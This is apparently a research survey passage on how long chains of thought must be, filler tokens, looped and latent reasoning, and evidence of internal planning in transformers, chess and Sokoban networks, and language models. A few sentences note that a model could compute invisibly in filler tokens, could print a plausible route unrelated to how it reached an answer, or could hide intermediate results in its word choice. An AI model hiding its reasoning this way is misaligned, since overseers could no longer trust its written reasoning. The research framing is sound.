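To prove that a chain must have a certain length, researchers have to assume some limit on what one pass can do. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, assume that wherever one cuts the input in two, only a fixed number of bits summarising the first part, and a fixed number of its tokens, can reach the second part. They prove that deciding whether one room leads to another then takes a number of written tokens at least proportional to the number of corridors. Their method uses up to about the square of the number of rooms, which matches this minimum when nearly every pair of rooms has a corridor.

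The limit for tracing a star-shaped map is much lower. Tomlinson and colleagues show that following *k* pointers through a list takes *k* tokens, however long the list is. Tracing a map with a thousand branches of 16 corridors therefore takes no more tokens than tracing one with two such branches.

In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) assume instead that each attention head reads only one position at a time. They prove that deciding whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s then requires a chain of thought proportional in length to the string. They first fix some of the input bits so that the heads keep reading those, which leaves each hidden state dependent on only a few of the unfixed bits. If the chain is short, fixing a few more bits determines every token in it and therefore the network's answer. But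 changing any one of the remaining bits changes the correct answer, so the network must sometimes be wrong.

Similar lower limits on the length of written reasoning apply to finding the median of a list and computing the middle digit of a product. The limit for determining whether a route exists is the number of connections times the logarithm of the number of points, and a written search achieves it.

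These limits partly reflect the simplified models used to prove them. Telling whether a count is odd or even is hard in the model of Amiri and colleagues but easy in that of Tomlinson and colleagues, where one bit of summary is enough. Tomlinson and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a string contains more 1s than 0s needs a long chain in their model, although an ordinary attention layer with enough precision can do it by averaging. The limits on finding routes are more convincing, because a fixed number of layers probably cannot solve that problem in one pass under any realistic assumptions.

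The limits may still describe trained networks quite well. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers to tell whether strings of up to 500 bits contain an odd or even number of 1s. The networks succeeded with a chain that gave the running result after every bit or every third bit, but not with much shorter chains. Tomlinson and colleagues found that the number of reasoning tokens GPT-5.2 used grew roughly in proportion to input size on all three of their problems. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic kind of attention allows much shorter chains that training can also find.

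### Problems outside P, and the use of memory

A model can't solve a problem outside P with a chain of thought of polynomial length, because a computer could run the model in polynomial time. Deciding whether a STRIPS plan exists is almost certainly outside P, and the known methods take exponential time in the worst case. Even when a model has found a plan, writing it out may take too long, because each additional fact can double the length of the shortest plan.

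Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation takes space as well as time, because the text grows by a token at every step, even if the simulated machine uses hardly any memory. Much of that text is not needed later. For example, the model that computes SHA-1 needs only the latest state and the string it is hashing, so software could delete the other 439,000 or so tokens during the computation.

The same idea works for any program. The model can write out the program's whole memory after each step, and software can then delete the previous copy. The window never has to hold much more than two copies, however long the program runs. A window that grows polynomially with the input is therefore enough for every problem in PSPACE, including STRIPS planning. Deleting text doesn't reduce the number of tokens the model has to write, which can still grow exponentially with the input.

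Bylander's method of splitting a plan at a middle state illustrates the trade-off between memory and time. For a problem with 20 facts, it stores about 20 states, or 400 facts, which easily fit in a context window. But it may have to try a million middle states at every level, which would take impossibly long. An ordinary search visits each state only once, but it must record which of the million states it has visited. That record is too large for a window of 256,000 tokens but easily fits in a file on disk. A model that can write to a file and look up single entries could therefore run the faster search. With 60 facts there are about 10^18 states, and neither method is practical.

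### Filler tokens

Some of the benefit of a chain of thought might come from having more positions at which to compute, rather than from the extra serial steps. To separate the two effects, theorists study *filler tokens*, such as a row of dots, which are given to the model as input instead of being generated by it. Since the dots are known in advance, the network can process them all at once, so they add parallel computation but no serial steps.

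Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0. The proof assigns each filler token one combination of positions in the input. For example, to determine whether any three numbers in a list of 100 add up to zero, the network can use a million filler tokens, test one triple at each, and then compute whether any test succeeded. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that results of this kind barely depend on the type of attention or the width of the network, although with a fixed number of bits the class shrinks to AC0.

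In principle, filler tokens could even replace the serial steps of the corridor puzzle. The network could assign one token to each possible sequence of 15 intermediate rooms and check all the sequences at once. But with 128 rooms, this would take about 4 × 10^31 filler tokens, while a written trace of a star-shaped map takes 15 tokens.

In an experiment by Wei and colleagues, a model told to print dots before its answer did no better than one that answered directly. Li and colleagues explain this by the difference between parallel and serial work. Amiri and colleagues found that dots helped their networks much less than written results did in telling whether a count was odd or even. They also prove that no polynomial number of dots is enough for that task in networks with one-position attention. Filler tokens such as dots still matter for safety because a model could use them for computation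 that nobody can read, but these results limit how much it could compute that way.

### Loops and latent thought

A network can also gain serial steps without writing anything. A *looped transformer* runs the same block of layers several times before it outputs a token. The doubling method for finding routes can use one loop for each doubling. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer with enough filler tokens can solve every problem in the class NC if the number of loops can grow as any fixed power of the logarithm of the input length. NC contains the problems that many processors working together can solve very quickly.

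In another design, *Coconut*, the network uses its last hidden state as the next input, in place of a token. Researchers use the term *latent thought* for both designs. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits, while a hidden state can hold thousands of numbers.

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares the two kinds of reasoning by drawing a computation as a graph, with a point for each intermediate result and an arrow to each result that depends on it. Written reasoning produces one result per token, so the number of tokens grows with the number of points. A looped network can produce all the results at the same level of the graph at once, so the number of loops grows only with the length of the longest path. In the corridor puzzle, the doubling method takes four loops, and the network updates a pointer for every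 room in each loop. A single written token can't hold all those pointers, so a model that reasons in text is better off tracing the route one room at a time.

TC^*k* is the class of problems that circuits like those of TC0 can solve if their depth may grow with log^*k* *n*. Xu and Sato prove that log^*k* *n* loops solve exactly the problems in TC^*k*, while log^*k* *n* written tokens stay within TC^(*k*−1). The limit on tokens holds because a chain of log^*k* *n* tokens consists of log^(*k*−1) *n* blocks of log *n* tokens, and each block adds only a constant depth. If the classes differ, as most theorists believe, loops can solve problems that the same number of written tokens cannot.

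Xu and Sato also trained small networks of both kinds. The table shows their accuracy in percent.

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining 64 elements of a non-solvable group | 0.8 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Deciding whether a route exists among 32 points | 95.8 | 99.0 | 81.4 | 100.0 |
| Evaluating an arithmetic expression | 99.4 | 99.7 | 47.6 | 82.5 |
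| Finding the smallest number of edits between two strings | 72.9 | 90.7 | 80.9 | 94.8 |

Loops needed far fewer repetitions, but each loop recomputes every position, so it takes more computation than writing a token. The theory also lets the looped network grow with the size of the computation, which the written method doesn't need. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about a proof by Saunshi and colleagues that *m* loops can reproduce *m* written steps. That construction also needs *m* extra positions, wider hidden states and more attention heads, so the loops alone don't explain its power.

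Loops can help with some ordinary language tasks too. Le and colleagues report that Saunshi and colleagues compared a normal 24-layer network with a 12-layer block run twice, both trained on the same amount of text. The looped network did better on mathematical word problems, scoring 34.3 compared with 29.3, but was worse at predicting text, with a perplexity of 7.90 compared with 7.40.

One possible advantage of written reasoning is that it can use chance. Latent steps are deterministic, but software can pick a written token at random, and later passes can read it. This helps with problems such as estimating the number of ways to colour a map so that neighbouring countries differ. The model can write down random colourings, check them and estimate the total from the results. Xu and Sato prove that written reasoning can solve some counting problems of this type that latent thought cannot,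 provided that randomised methods are sometimes fundamentally faster than deterministic ones. Many complexity theorists doubt that assumption because they expect a deterministic method can always do the same with at most a polynomial slowdown. For some counting problems, though, nobody has found such a method.

### Whether models find useful chains

Most of these proofs show only that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal say their constructions don't imply that a transformer can learn to use its intermediate steps well.

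*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a one-layer transformer learns to track a state step by step when trained with gradient descent, the standard training method. The proof is limited to one small case, which includes shuffles like those of the five cups.

How well the network solves problems longer than those it trained on depends on the task. If exactly one action leads from each state to each other state, as with a dial that can turn by any amount, a network trained on short problems can solve much longer ones. With shuffles, many different actions move an object from one given place to another. These draw attention away from the relevant step, so the network can solve problems only a few times longer than those in training. Huang and colleagues prove that the network can overcome this limit by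 training on its own solutions, with each round doubling the length of the problems it can solve.

In this proof, however, the first training examples already contain correct chains, so the network learns a method it has been shown rather than discovering one. A model may also fail to use a method it could carry out. When Tomlinson and colleagues switched off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to count the 1s in a string one by one, it often refused or jumped straight to a wrong total.

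The proofs also do not show that a model's text describes the computation that produced its answer. In the constructions, every token is a result that later passes need, but a trained model might find the answer in its hidden states and then print a plausible route to go with it. This could easily happen with a route of 16 corridors, which a deep enough network can find in one pass.

A model cannot reach its answer without using its written reasoning when the task needs more serial steps than the model has layers. An ordinary transformer can return a result to its first layer only through the tokens it writes, so unless someone finds a shortcut for SHA-1, the results of 40,000 rounds of SHA-1 have to pass through those tokens. The tokens need not be readable, since a model could in principle encode the results in its choice of words while the text appeared to be about something else.

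## Experiments with networks trained on route-finding, puzzles and games

Training can produce the look-ahead methods that the proofs show are possible, but whether it does depends heavily on the examples and the training target. Small transformers have learned to search maps they had never seen. In a chess network, changing the hidden states that represent later moves changes the network's choice of first move. With different examples or a different training target, however, a similar network may do no better than guessing.

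### One map, stored in the weights

In the corridor puzzle, every prompt describes a new building. *ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) studied an easier version in which the building never changes. The network is trained on many routes through it. A prompt then gives only a start and a goal, and the network has to write a route between them.

Wang and colleagues prove that one layer with one attention head is enough to find a route. The weights store two tables, A and R. A(*i*, *k*) is 1 if a corridor leads from room *i* to room *k*, and R(*t*, *k*) is 1 if some route leads from room *k* to room *t*. To get from room *i* to room *t*, the network can next enter any room *k* for which both entries are 1. Attention finds the goal and retrieves its row of R, while the feed-forward step retrieves the current room's row of A. The network adds the two rows, so the rooms that meet both conditions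 score highest.

To find out what training would put in these tables, Wang and colleagues analysed a simplified network with two learned tables, M and V, in place of A and R. Its probability of entering room *k* is

P(k | i, t) = exp(M(i, k) + V(t, k)) / Σⱼ exp(M(i, j) + V(t, j))

If the training routes pass through room *i* but never go from there to room *k*, every training step lowers M(*i*, *k*). M therefore comes to mark the corridors that the training routes use. Similarly, V comes to mark the rooms that appeared on training routes to each goal, which are only some of the rooms that lead to it.

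Suppose the training routes include 2→3→5 and 5→6→8, and room 2 has another exit to room 7. Joining the two routes makes one that leads from room 2 to room 8. But if no training route to room 8 passed through room 3, nothing in V favours room 3 over room 7, and the network's choice between them is a guess.

The results of experiments with ordinary transformers on maps of 100 to 500 rooms were consistent with this analysis. In the more accurate one-layer networks, almost all the attention went to the goal. The weights for rooms that led to a goal only by routes not seen in training were about as low as those for rooms that didn't lead there at all. Accuracy was usually much lower when reaching the goal required joining several training routes, even with six layers and six attention heads.

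Wang and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of current transformer architectures. That seems too strong, because their own construction solves every pair of rooms. They also attribute the failure to the training objective, which rewards matching the observed routes but not working out new connections.

They repeated the experiment on Blocksworld, a planning benchmark, treating the 73 arrangements of four blocks as rooms. After training on 80% of the pairs of arrangements, the networks were almost perfect on the rest. But none of the test pairs required joining routes in the way that had caused errors before.

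Such a network is close to a stored policy because it learned during training which rooms lead where. It still takes the goal as an input, so a different goal produces a different route.

### A shortcut on star-shaped maps

Stored tables don't help when every prompt contains a new map. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 Large and Mamba (which is not a transformer) to print the whole route from the centre of a star-shaped map to a goal at the end of one branch. In each experiment, all 200,000 training maps had the same shape but different room numbers. The networks learned almost all the training maps perfectly, but on new maps with *d* branches they got about one route in *d* right.

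Bachmann and Nagarajan blame *teacher forcing*, the usual practice of supplying the correct earlier tokens during training. When the network learns to predict the third room on a route, its input already contains the second. Each room after the centre has only one exit, so the network can look up the next room without considering the goal. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

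The shortcut works for every step except the first. Once the network has learned it, only the first step still produces error to learn from, and getting just some of that step's look-ups right doesn't reduce the error. If there are *C* candidate operations for each of *l* look-ups, a learner may have to try *C*^*l* combinations.

To check that the networks used the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a randomly chosen first room. On maps with up to ten branches, the networks followed that room's branch to its end at least 96% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

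When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave a small transformer the correct first room, it completed even routes of length 40 almost perfectly, so its only real difficulty was choosing the branch. This problem differs from the familiar complaint that small errors accumulate. In that case, if each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing an error.

They then changed the training in two ways. In one version, the network wrote the route backwards from the goal, so every step was a simple look-up. In the other, called *teacherless* training, dummy tokens replaced the correct earlier rooms, so the network had to predict the whole route from the map alone. The table shows the percentage of new routes that GPT-2 Large got right. Route lengths include the centre.

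| Map | Usual training | Teacherless | Reversed route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 branches, routes of 5 rooms | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 5 branches, routes of 5 rooms | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 branches, routes of 5 rooms | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 branches, routes of 5 rooms | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 2 branches, routes of 20 rooms | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

With teacherless training, the small transformer succeeded only on the smallest map, and Mamba failed on every map. Where GPT-2 Large succeeded, it must have traced the branch in its hidden states before printing the first room. On one map, its accuracy rose earlier in training for rooms nearer the goal, as expected if it was learning to work backwards. This looks like latent planning, although Bachmann and Nagarajan didn't change the hidden states to confirm it.

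They expect the same problem in other tasks that require settling a later part before an earlier one, such as writing a story whose opening sets up a twist. They conjecture that a network trained on stories in the usual way would improvise arbitrary twists and explain them afterwards, but they didn't test this. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that they offered the star-shaped maps as a counterexample to the view that next-token prediction is enough to learn any task. The results support a narrower conclusion, because the training maps within each experiment all had the same shape and route length.

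### Learning to search new maps

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, successfully trained small transformers to print only the first step of a route. This removes the shortcut, because there are no later steps to predict, but it also leaves the network with only the difficult token to learn from. They mixed easy and hard examples and used 883 million maps, more than 4,000 times as many as Bachmann and Nagarajan.

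The networks had six layers and handled maps of up to 41 rooms. Saparov and colleagues measured difficulty by how many steps ahead a solver must look to rule out the wrong branches. In ordinary random maps, this is usually one or two steps, and a network trained on such maps was already inaccurate at five. Another network trained on maps that required one to 20 steps with equal frequency and were designed so that simple rules of thumb would fail. It was nearly perfect on new maps of every kind tested. A network trained on maps that required at most 12 steps also handled 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

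To find out how these networks worked, Saparov and colleagues altered individual attention links and recorded which changes affected the answer. They then altered the input to see what information each important link depended on. They found the same method on almost all the maps. Each room's hidden state stores a set of rooms reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets.

This is essentially the doubling method from the proofs, and the networks learned it in training rather than being programmed with it. The same analysis did not find it in an untrained network. The trained networks often merged smaller sets than they could have, probably because they had more layers than they needed. This may explain why the network trained on up to 12 steps failed beyond 14.

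Unlike text-generating models, the networks could attend to later positions. Ma and Sojoudi assume the same ability in their look-ahead theorem. Saparov and colleagues also tried a design closer to that of current language models and found that the difficulty grew with map size in the same way.

With eight layers and 236 million examples, the share of training runs that succeeded fell almost to zero as the maps grew. Larger networks didn't reliably do better. The task was easier when the network wrote out its steps. Three layers were then enough to learn depth-first search at every map size tested, though larger maps were still harder to learn. Larger networks learned this version from fewer examples but used more computation in total.

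Saparov and colleagues conclude that future transformers will not learn to search with standard training. Their experiments used small networks that learned a single task from scratch, and they acknowledge that much larger networks, or training that moves gradually from easy to hard maps, might do better. These results are good evidence that a method a network can express may still be hard to learn through training.

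### Training a network to look ahead

A more direct approach is to reward the network for predicting what comes later. In a four-by-four Sudoku, for example, the first empty cell might seem to allow either 1 or 3. If a later cell in the same row can only be 3, the first must be 1, so a network that fills in cells from left to right needs to work out the later cell before it fills in the first.

In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) trained networks to do this with a method called *latent lookahead*. Before outputting a token, the network feeds its last hidden state back in as an input and repeats this several times. The first of these states is trained to predict the next token, the second to predict the one after that, and so on. The states can all attend to one another, so information about a later cell can change the prediction for an earlier one.

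Noci and colleagues compared two-layer transformers trained in this way with ordinary ones and with ones given the same number of filler tokens. ProsQA is a puzzle about which of two points can be reached from a starting point. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Task | Ordinary training | Filler tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0 | 86.0 | 93.5 |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5 | 12.5 | 35.5 |
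| ProsQA | 80.5 | 82.5 | 91.8 |
| Mazes | 18.5 | 19.5 | 21.5 |

The gain on full Sudoku is large, but the gain on mazes amounts to about six of the 200 test mazes.

Extra serial steps alone don't seem to explain the improvement. An ordinary transformer with 32 layers solved 80% of the small Sudokus, while latent lookahead with 15 passes through two layers solved 89%. The 32-layer network had at least as many serial steps, but it may have overfit its 1,800 training puzzles. In a separate comparison, repeated passes helped even when training rewarded only the last hidden state, but they helped more when it rewarded each state for predicting its own future token.

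Adding latent lookahead to small pretrained language models made little difference in experiments by Noci and colleagues. On one mathematics test, the score of a model with a billion weights rose from 24.0% to 26.8% with six lookahead steps, but fell to 23.0% with four. They suggest that pretrained models may already look ahead, but also say that such models seem to struggle to learn the method. The second explanation fits their Sudoku results better, since the pretrained model they tested gained nothing from the method and still failed on most puzzles.

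### How far ahead hidden states carry information

How far ahead a network looks may depend on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained networks the size of the smallest GPT-3 model either on sentences from an invented grammar or on finding routes of four or six rooms. The researchers then measured how much information the hidden states for the prompt contained about the network's state at each later token.

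A second network first compressed these hidden states into a limited number of codes. If *a* is the code for the prompt and *b* is the code for a later token, their *mutual information* is

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Mutual information is zero if one code gives no information about the other, and it increases as they become more closely related. For the invented grammar, it fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens, but for routes it stayed high. On the short routes, the prompt's hidden states contained more information about the second room after the start than about the first, which would make sense if the network worked backwards from the goal.

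Each map contained two correct routes and a decoy. When the network printed one correct route, its hidden states for the prompt also carried information about the other. On short routes, they carried 7.6 times as much information about this alternative as about the decoy, but on long routes only 1.45 times as much. Training the network to predict several tokens at once raised the ratio on long routes to 1.82 and accuracy from 60% to 85%.

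Ustaomeroglu and colleagues read this as a sign that the network keeps alternatives available. It could also result from searching backwards from the goal, which would find both correct routes but not the decoy. The 60% accuracy is also unimpressive, because if all three routes leave the start, as they seem to in the paper's example, picking one at random and following it would succeed about two thirds of the time.

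Like a probe, mutual information doesn't show that the network uses what its hidden states contain. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues rely only on comparisons within each task and don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. The contrast between grammar and routes is still informative because the same architecture carried information much further ahead when the task required it.

### Checking plans longer than those in training

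A network that has learned to check short plans cannot always check longer ones. Sarrof and colleagues found that its ability to do so depends on how the actions in the plan affect the facts.

Suppose a plan adds coloured balls to a bag and removes them. In a strict version of the task, an action may add a red ball only if the bag has none, and remove one only if the bag has one. If the bag starts empty, the network can compute whether it contains a red ball by subtracting the number of red removals from the number of red additions. After "add red, remove red, add red", the result is 2 − 1 = 1, so the bag contains a red ball.

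In a lenient version, adding red twice has the same effect as adding it once. After "add red, add red, remove red", subtracting the number of removals from the number of additions gives 1, but the bag contains no red. The network therefore has to find the last action that affected red.

Sarrof and colleagues prove that transformers can learn a way of counting that works on longer plans if every effect really changes a fact, as in the strict version, or if actions never make a fact false. Their proof assumes an idealised learner that picks the simplest suitable transformer, which gradient descent may not do. For lenient tasks, they predict that the method will usually fail on longer plans. The attention head that Núñez-Molina and colleagues designed can find the last relevant action at any distance, so some transformer could handle these tasks, and the obstacle is what standard transformers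 learn.

Eight-layer networks with the GPT-2 architecture were trained to judge whether plans of up to 100 actions were valid. Half the plans were valid, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. On plans of 181 to 200 actions with 15 objects, accuracy was 99.3% for the strict version of the colour task and 63.5% for the lenient one. In a task where a robot carries balls between rooms, with 140 objects and up to 199 actions, accuracy was 98.1% for the strict version and 90.1% for a version in which actions never made a fact false.

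The sharpest contrast was in Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or off. A press has conditional effects, because the result depends on which of those lights are already on. The networks did no better than guessing when checking plans written this way, even plans as short as those in training. When Sarrof and colleagues used a separate action for each combination of light states, the networks checked long plans almost perfectly.

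This reformulation makes the task easier, much as written reasoning does. Each action's name now specifies which lights were on before the press, so the plan records intermediate results that the network would otherwise have to work out. Sarrof and colleagues judge that seven of ten planning tasks from a 2023 competition meet the strict condition, so many common planning tasks may be suitable for transformers.

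### Look-ahead in a chess network

The best evidence that one forward pass can use future actions comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. Its network is a transformer with one input position for each square of the board instead of each token of a text. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) examined the network without the search program that normally uses it.

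The puzzles used to test the chess network Leela had a single best line of play and were hard to judge without considering later moves. Leela makes the first and third moves, and its opponent makes the second. A probe could read the best third move from Leela's hidden states with 92% accuracy.

To test whether the network uses this information, Jenner and colleagues made a slightly altered version of each puzzle and replaced the hidden state at one square with the state from the altered version. This had little effect on the first move for most squares, but at the square where the third move would end, it made the network much less likely to choose the correct first move. They also found attention heads that carry information from that square to the square where the first move ends. Information about a later move therefore helps to select an earlier one, which is the main requirement for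 latent planning.

The squares of the second move mattered much less, and Jenner and colleagues don't know why. They selected puzzles where the network was likely to look ahead, so it is unclear how often it does so in ordinary positions.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extended the experiments to longer puzzles. Replacing states at the square of the fifth move also affected the network's choice of first move in most groups of puzzles. The seventh move, Leela's fourth, seems to be near the limit of how far ahead the network looks, and a probe could read it only weakly. The study also found signs that the network considers more than one line of play. The importance of later squares varied greatly between types of puzzle, so the network may not apply one general search procedure to all of them.

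Even when Leela looks ahead, the result doesn't always determine its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the interventions on puzzles whose solution appears in Leela's earlier layers but not in its final output. It attributes these failures to learned preferences for certain moves, which override the look-ahead. Evidence that a network contains a planning mechanism is therefore not enough to predict what the network will do.

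These results support dxu's conjecture that AlphaZero's network takes later moves into account within a forward pass, at least for a closely related network. They also show that a transformer can learn to do this without writing anything down. But we can infer little about language models from how far ahead Leela looks. Leela's attention runs in both directions across a complete board, unlike a language model's, and it learned to predict moves supplied by a search program. Ordinary text contains fewer clear examples of choices that depend on later steps.

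### Plans in Sokoban networks

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so a single wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that learned the game from rewards alone, without being given a planning procedure or a model of how the game works.

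Bush and colleagues' probes could read, for each square, how the player would later enter it and which way a box would later leave it. Together, these predictions formed a route for the player and the boxes. When the researchers changed the hidden states to represent a different route, the network's later moves changed to match. The plans seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares at the same time. The network began to form them at about the same stage of training as it began to solve more puzzles when given extra time to compute.

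*Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque et al., 2024) reports a plan representation that predicted the network's actions about 50 steps ahead and affected them. The plan became longer and more accurate over the first few steps. The network sometimes walked in circles at the start of a puzzle, which gave it more time to compute before it pushed a box.

Both studies are good evidence that training on rewards can produce internal plans. However, the Sokoban networks are recurrent. They carry their hidden states from one move to the next, so they can keep improving a plan without writing it down. An ordinary language model would have to write out intermediate results if improving the plan took more serial steps than the model has layers.

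## Finding planned words inside language models: probing and intervention

Language models sometimes select a word in advance and then choose the preceding words to fit it, much as the chess and Sokoban networks use later moves to choose earlier ones. The clearest cases involve a single word or rhyme no more than about ten tokens ahead, and researchers disagree about how common such cases are.

### Reading later tokens from one hidden state

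The simplest kind of probe is a *linear probe*. It multiplies a hidden state *h* by a table of numbers W, adds a vector *b*, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

*Softmax* makes the scores positive and scales them to add up to one. To train the probe, researchers run a language model on many texts, record its hidden states, and adjust W and *b*, but not the language model, until the probe predicts something about each text, such as the token two places later. They then test the probe on new texts. A linear probe can only weight the numbers in a hidden state and add them up, so it can do little computation of its own.

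In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) looked for later tokens in the hidden states of the open model GPT-J. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J continues with "New York City". They used two methods to test whether the hidden state at "in" already carried "York". They trained linear probes, and they also put that hidden state in place of the one at the last token of a general prompt, such as "Tell me something about", and checked whether the model continued with "New York".

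The transplant worked best when ten vectors, trained to help the model use the transplanted state, replaced the words of the general prompt. With states from the middle layers, this version predicted later tokens with more than 48% accuracy. A table of word pairs, which predicts each token from the one before it, reached 20.1%.

Some of this success came from favourable conditions. Pal and colleagues tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. They also supplied the correct tokens in between, so the model only had to produce "York" after "New". Accuracy was 95% where the model's confidence in its next token was at least 90%, but 26% where it was below 30%. And "New York City" is a single name, so a state that leads to its first word will naturally carry information about the rest.

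### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) tried to separate two reasons a hidden state can contain information about later tokens. The model may compute something because it will help with later tokens, even though it is useless for the next one, which the paper calls *pre-caching*. Or the information that best predicts the next token may also happen to help with later ones, which it calls *breadcrumbs*.

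Training can reward pre-caching. Let ℓⱼ be the prediction error at position *j*, and let θᵢ be the network's weights as it uses them at position *i*. Training adjusts the weights according to the sum

Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∇θᵢ ℓⱼ

where ∇θᵢ ℓⱼ measures how a small change in the weights at position *i* would affect the error at position *j*. The terms with *j* = *i* improve the present prediction. The terms with *j* > *i* reward computation at one position for reducing errors at later ones, which is the correction that habryka accepted in the 2024 dialogue. Wu and colleagues trained networks without these later terms and called the result *myopic*. The difference in performance between an ordinary network and a myopic one measures how much pre-caching helps.

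They first designed a task that needs it. A two-layer network reads a series of random numbers. It usually has to output the current number, but with probability *p* it has to output this sum over the previous ten numbers:

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

Ten sines are a lot to compute at once, so it is better to compute the sine of each number as it arrives and store it. Ordinary networks learned to do this even with *p* = 0.01, when each stored sine had a 90% chance of never being used. Their error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for myopic networks and 1.26 for a network that always outputs zero.

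On ordinary text, pre-caching mattered much less. Wu and colleagues trained networks the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights. The ordinary network had a perplexity of about 27 and the myopic one about 30, while a network that couldn't read anything from earlier positions had a perplexity of about 206. Most of the useful information in earlier hidden states was therefore breadcrumbs.

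The gap widened with size in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion weights. These runs started from models that had already undergone ordinary pretraining, so myopic training had to undo any existing pre-caching as well as prevent more. The training texts were only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room to prepare far ahead. Even clear pre-caching need not be planning, because a network can store a sine value for later use without aiming at any outcome.

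### Why a predictable future is not yet a plan

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, found that probes can predict much more than the next few tokens, and they describe this as planning. From hidden states at the prompt, they predicted the length and confidence of the coming answer, the number of reasoning steps, the character a story would introduce, and the model's final choice on a multiple-choice question.

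The answer depends on the prompt, though, so any summary of the prompt may help predict it. A story that opens at the seaside is more likely to feature a crab than one that opens on a farm, and a probe could learn this even if the model chose the animal only when it reached the word.

Hanna and Ameisen's extreme case is a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe can predict that 8 and 10 come next, but the model only adds two each time and doesn't print 6 in order to get to 8.

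Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the same was true of the story result. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced an animal. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta that Dong and colleagues had also used, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well. They then replaced all the hidden states at the prompt's last token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the output switched to the second prompt's animal less than 10% of the time, and in most cases it didn't change at all.

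This experiment doesn't fully rule out an early choice. The intervention didn't change the rest of the prompt, so the model could still have read the original animal from hidden states at earlier tokens. But the text also showed little sign of preparation. One continuation mentions "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives would fit many other animals.

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for latent planning. First, the model must have an internal representation of a word or concept that comes later than the next token, and this representation must cause the model to produce that word or concept (*forward planning*). Second, the same representation must cause the model to choose earlier words that lead up to it (*backward planning*).

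The second condition excludes many cases that satisfy the first. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" after reading "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from printing "Austin" later. But the word "is" would come next whatever the capital was called, so the representation of "Austin" probably played no part in choosing "is".

### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

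"Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant". The article comes first, but the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word. Hanna and Ameisen used sentences like this to test five Qwen-3 models, which are open models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba.

To look inside the models, they used *transcoders*, networks trained to reproduce the output of each feed-forward step through a much longer vector in which most numbers are zero. Each number in this vector is a *feature*, and ideally it responds to a single concept. In the largest of the five models, features for "accountant" became active at the word "is". These activated other features that raised the probability of "an".

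The test set contained 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which required "an". A model that always printed "a" would be right 77% of the time, so the researchers measured accuracy for each article separately. Every model was right on more than 80% of the "a" cases. On the "an" cases, the two smallest models always printed "a", the middle two did better, and the largest was right more than 80% of the time.

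Hanna and Ameisen then set the features for the planned word to zero, which made the models less likely to print a correct "an". When they made those features five times stronger in cases that a model had got wrong, "an" became much more likely. Strengthening random features didn't help. Neither change to the planned-word features had much effect on "a", the more common article, which seems to be the default.

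The vector for "accountant" might resemble the vector for "an", in which case strengthening one would automatically promote the other. To test this, the researchers changed the "accountant" features while holding all other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, so most of it must normally pass through intermediate features, such as those that promote "an".

Another objection is that a model may treat "an accountant" as one long word. This is harder to argue for sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue with "is 1". The models with 8 billion weights or more chose "is" correctly. Smaller ones could do the subtraction but didn't use the result to choose the verb, so they usually wrote "are" and produced sentences like "there are 1 dog".

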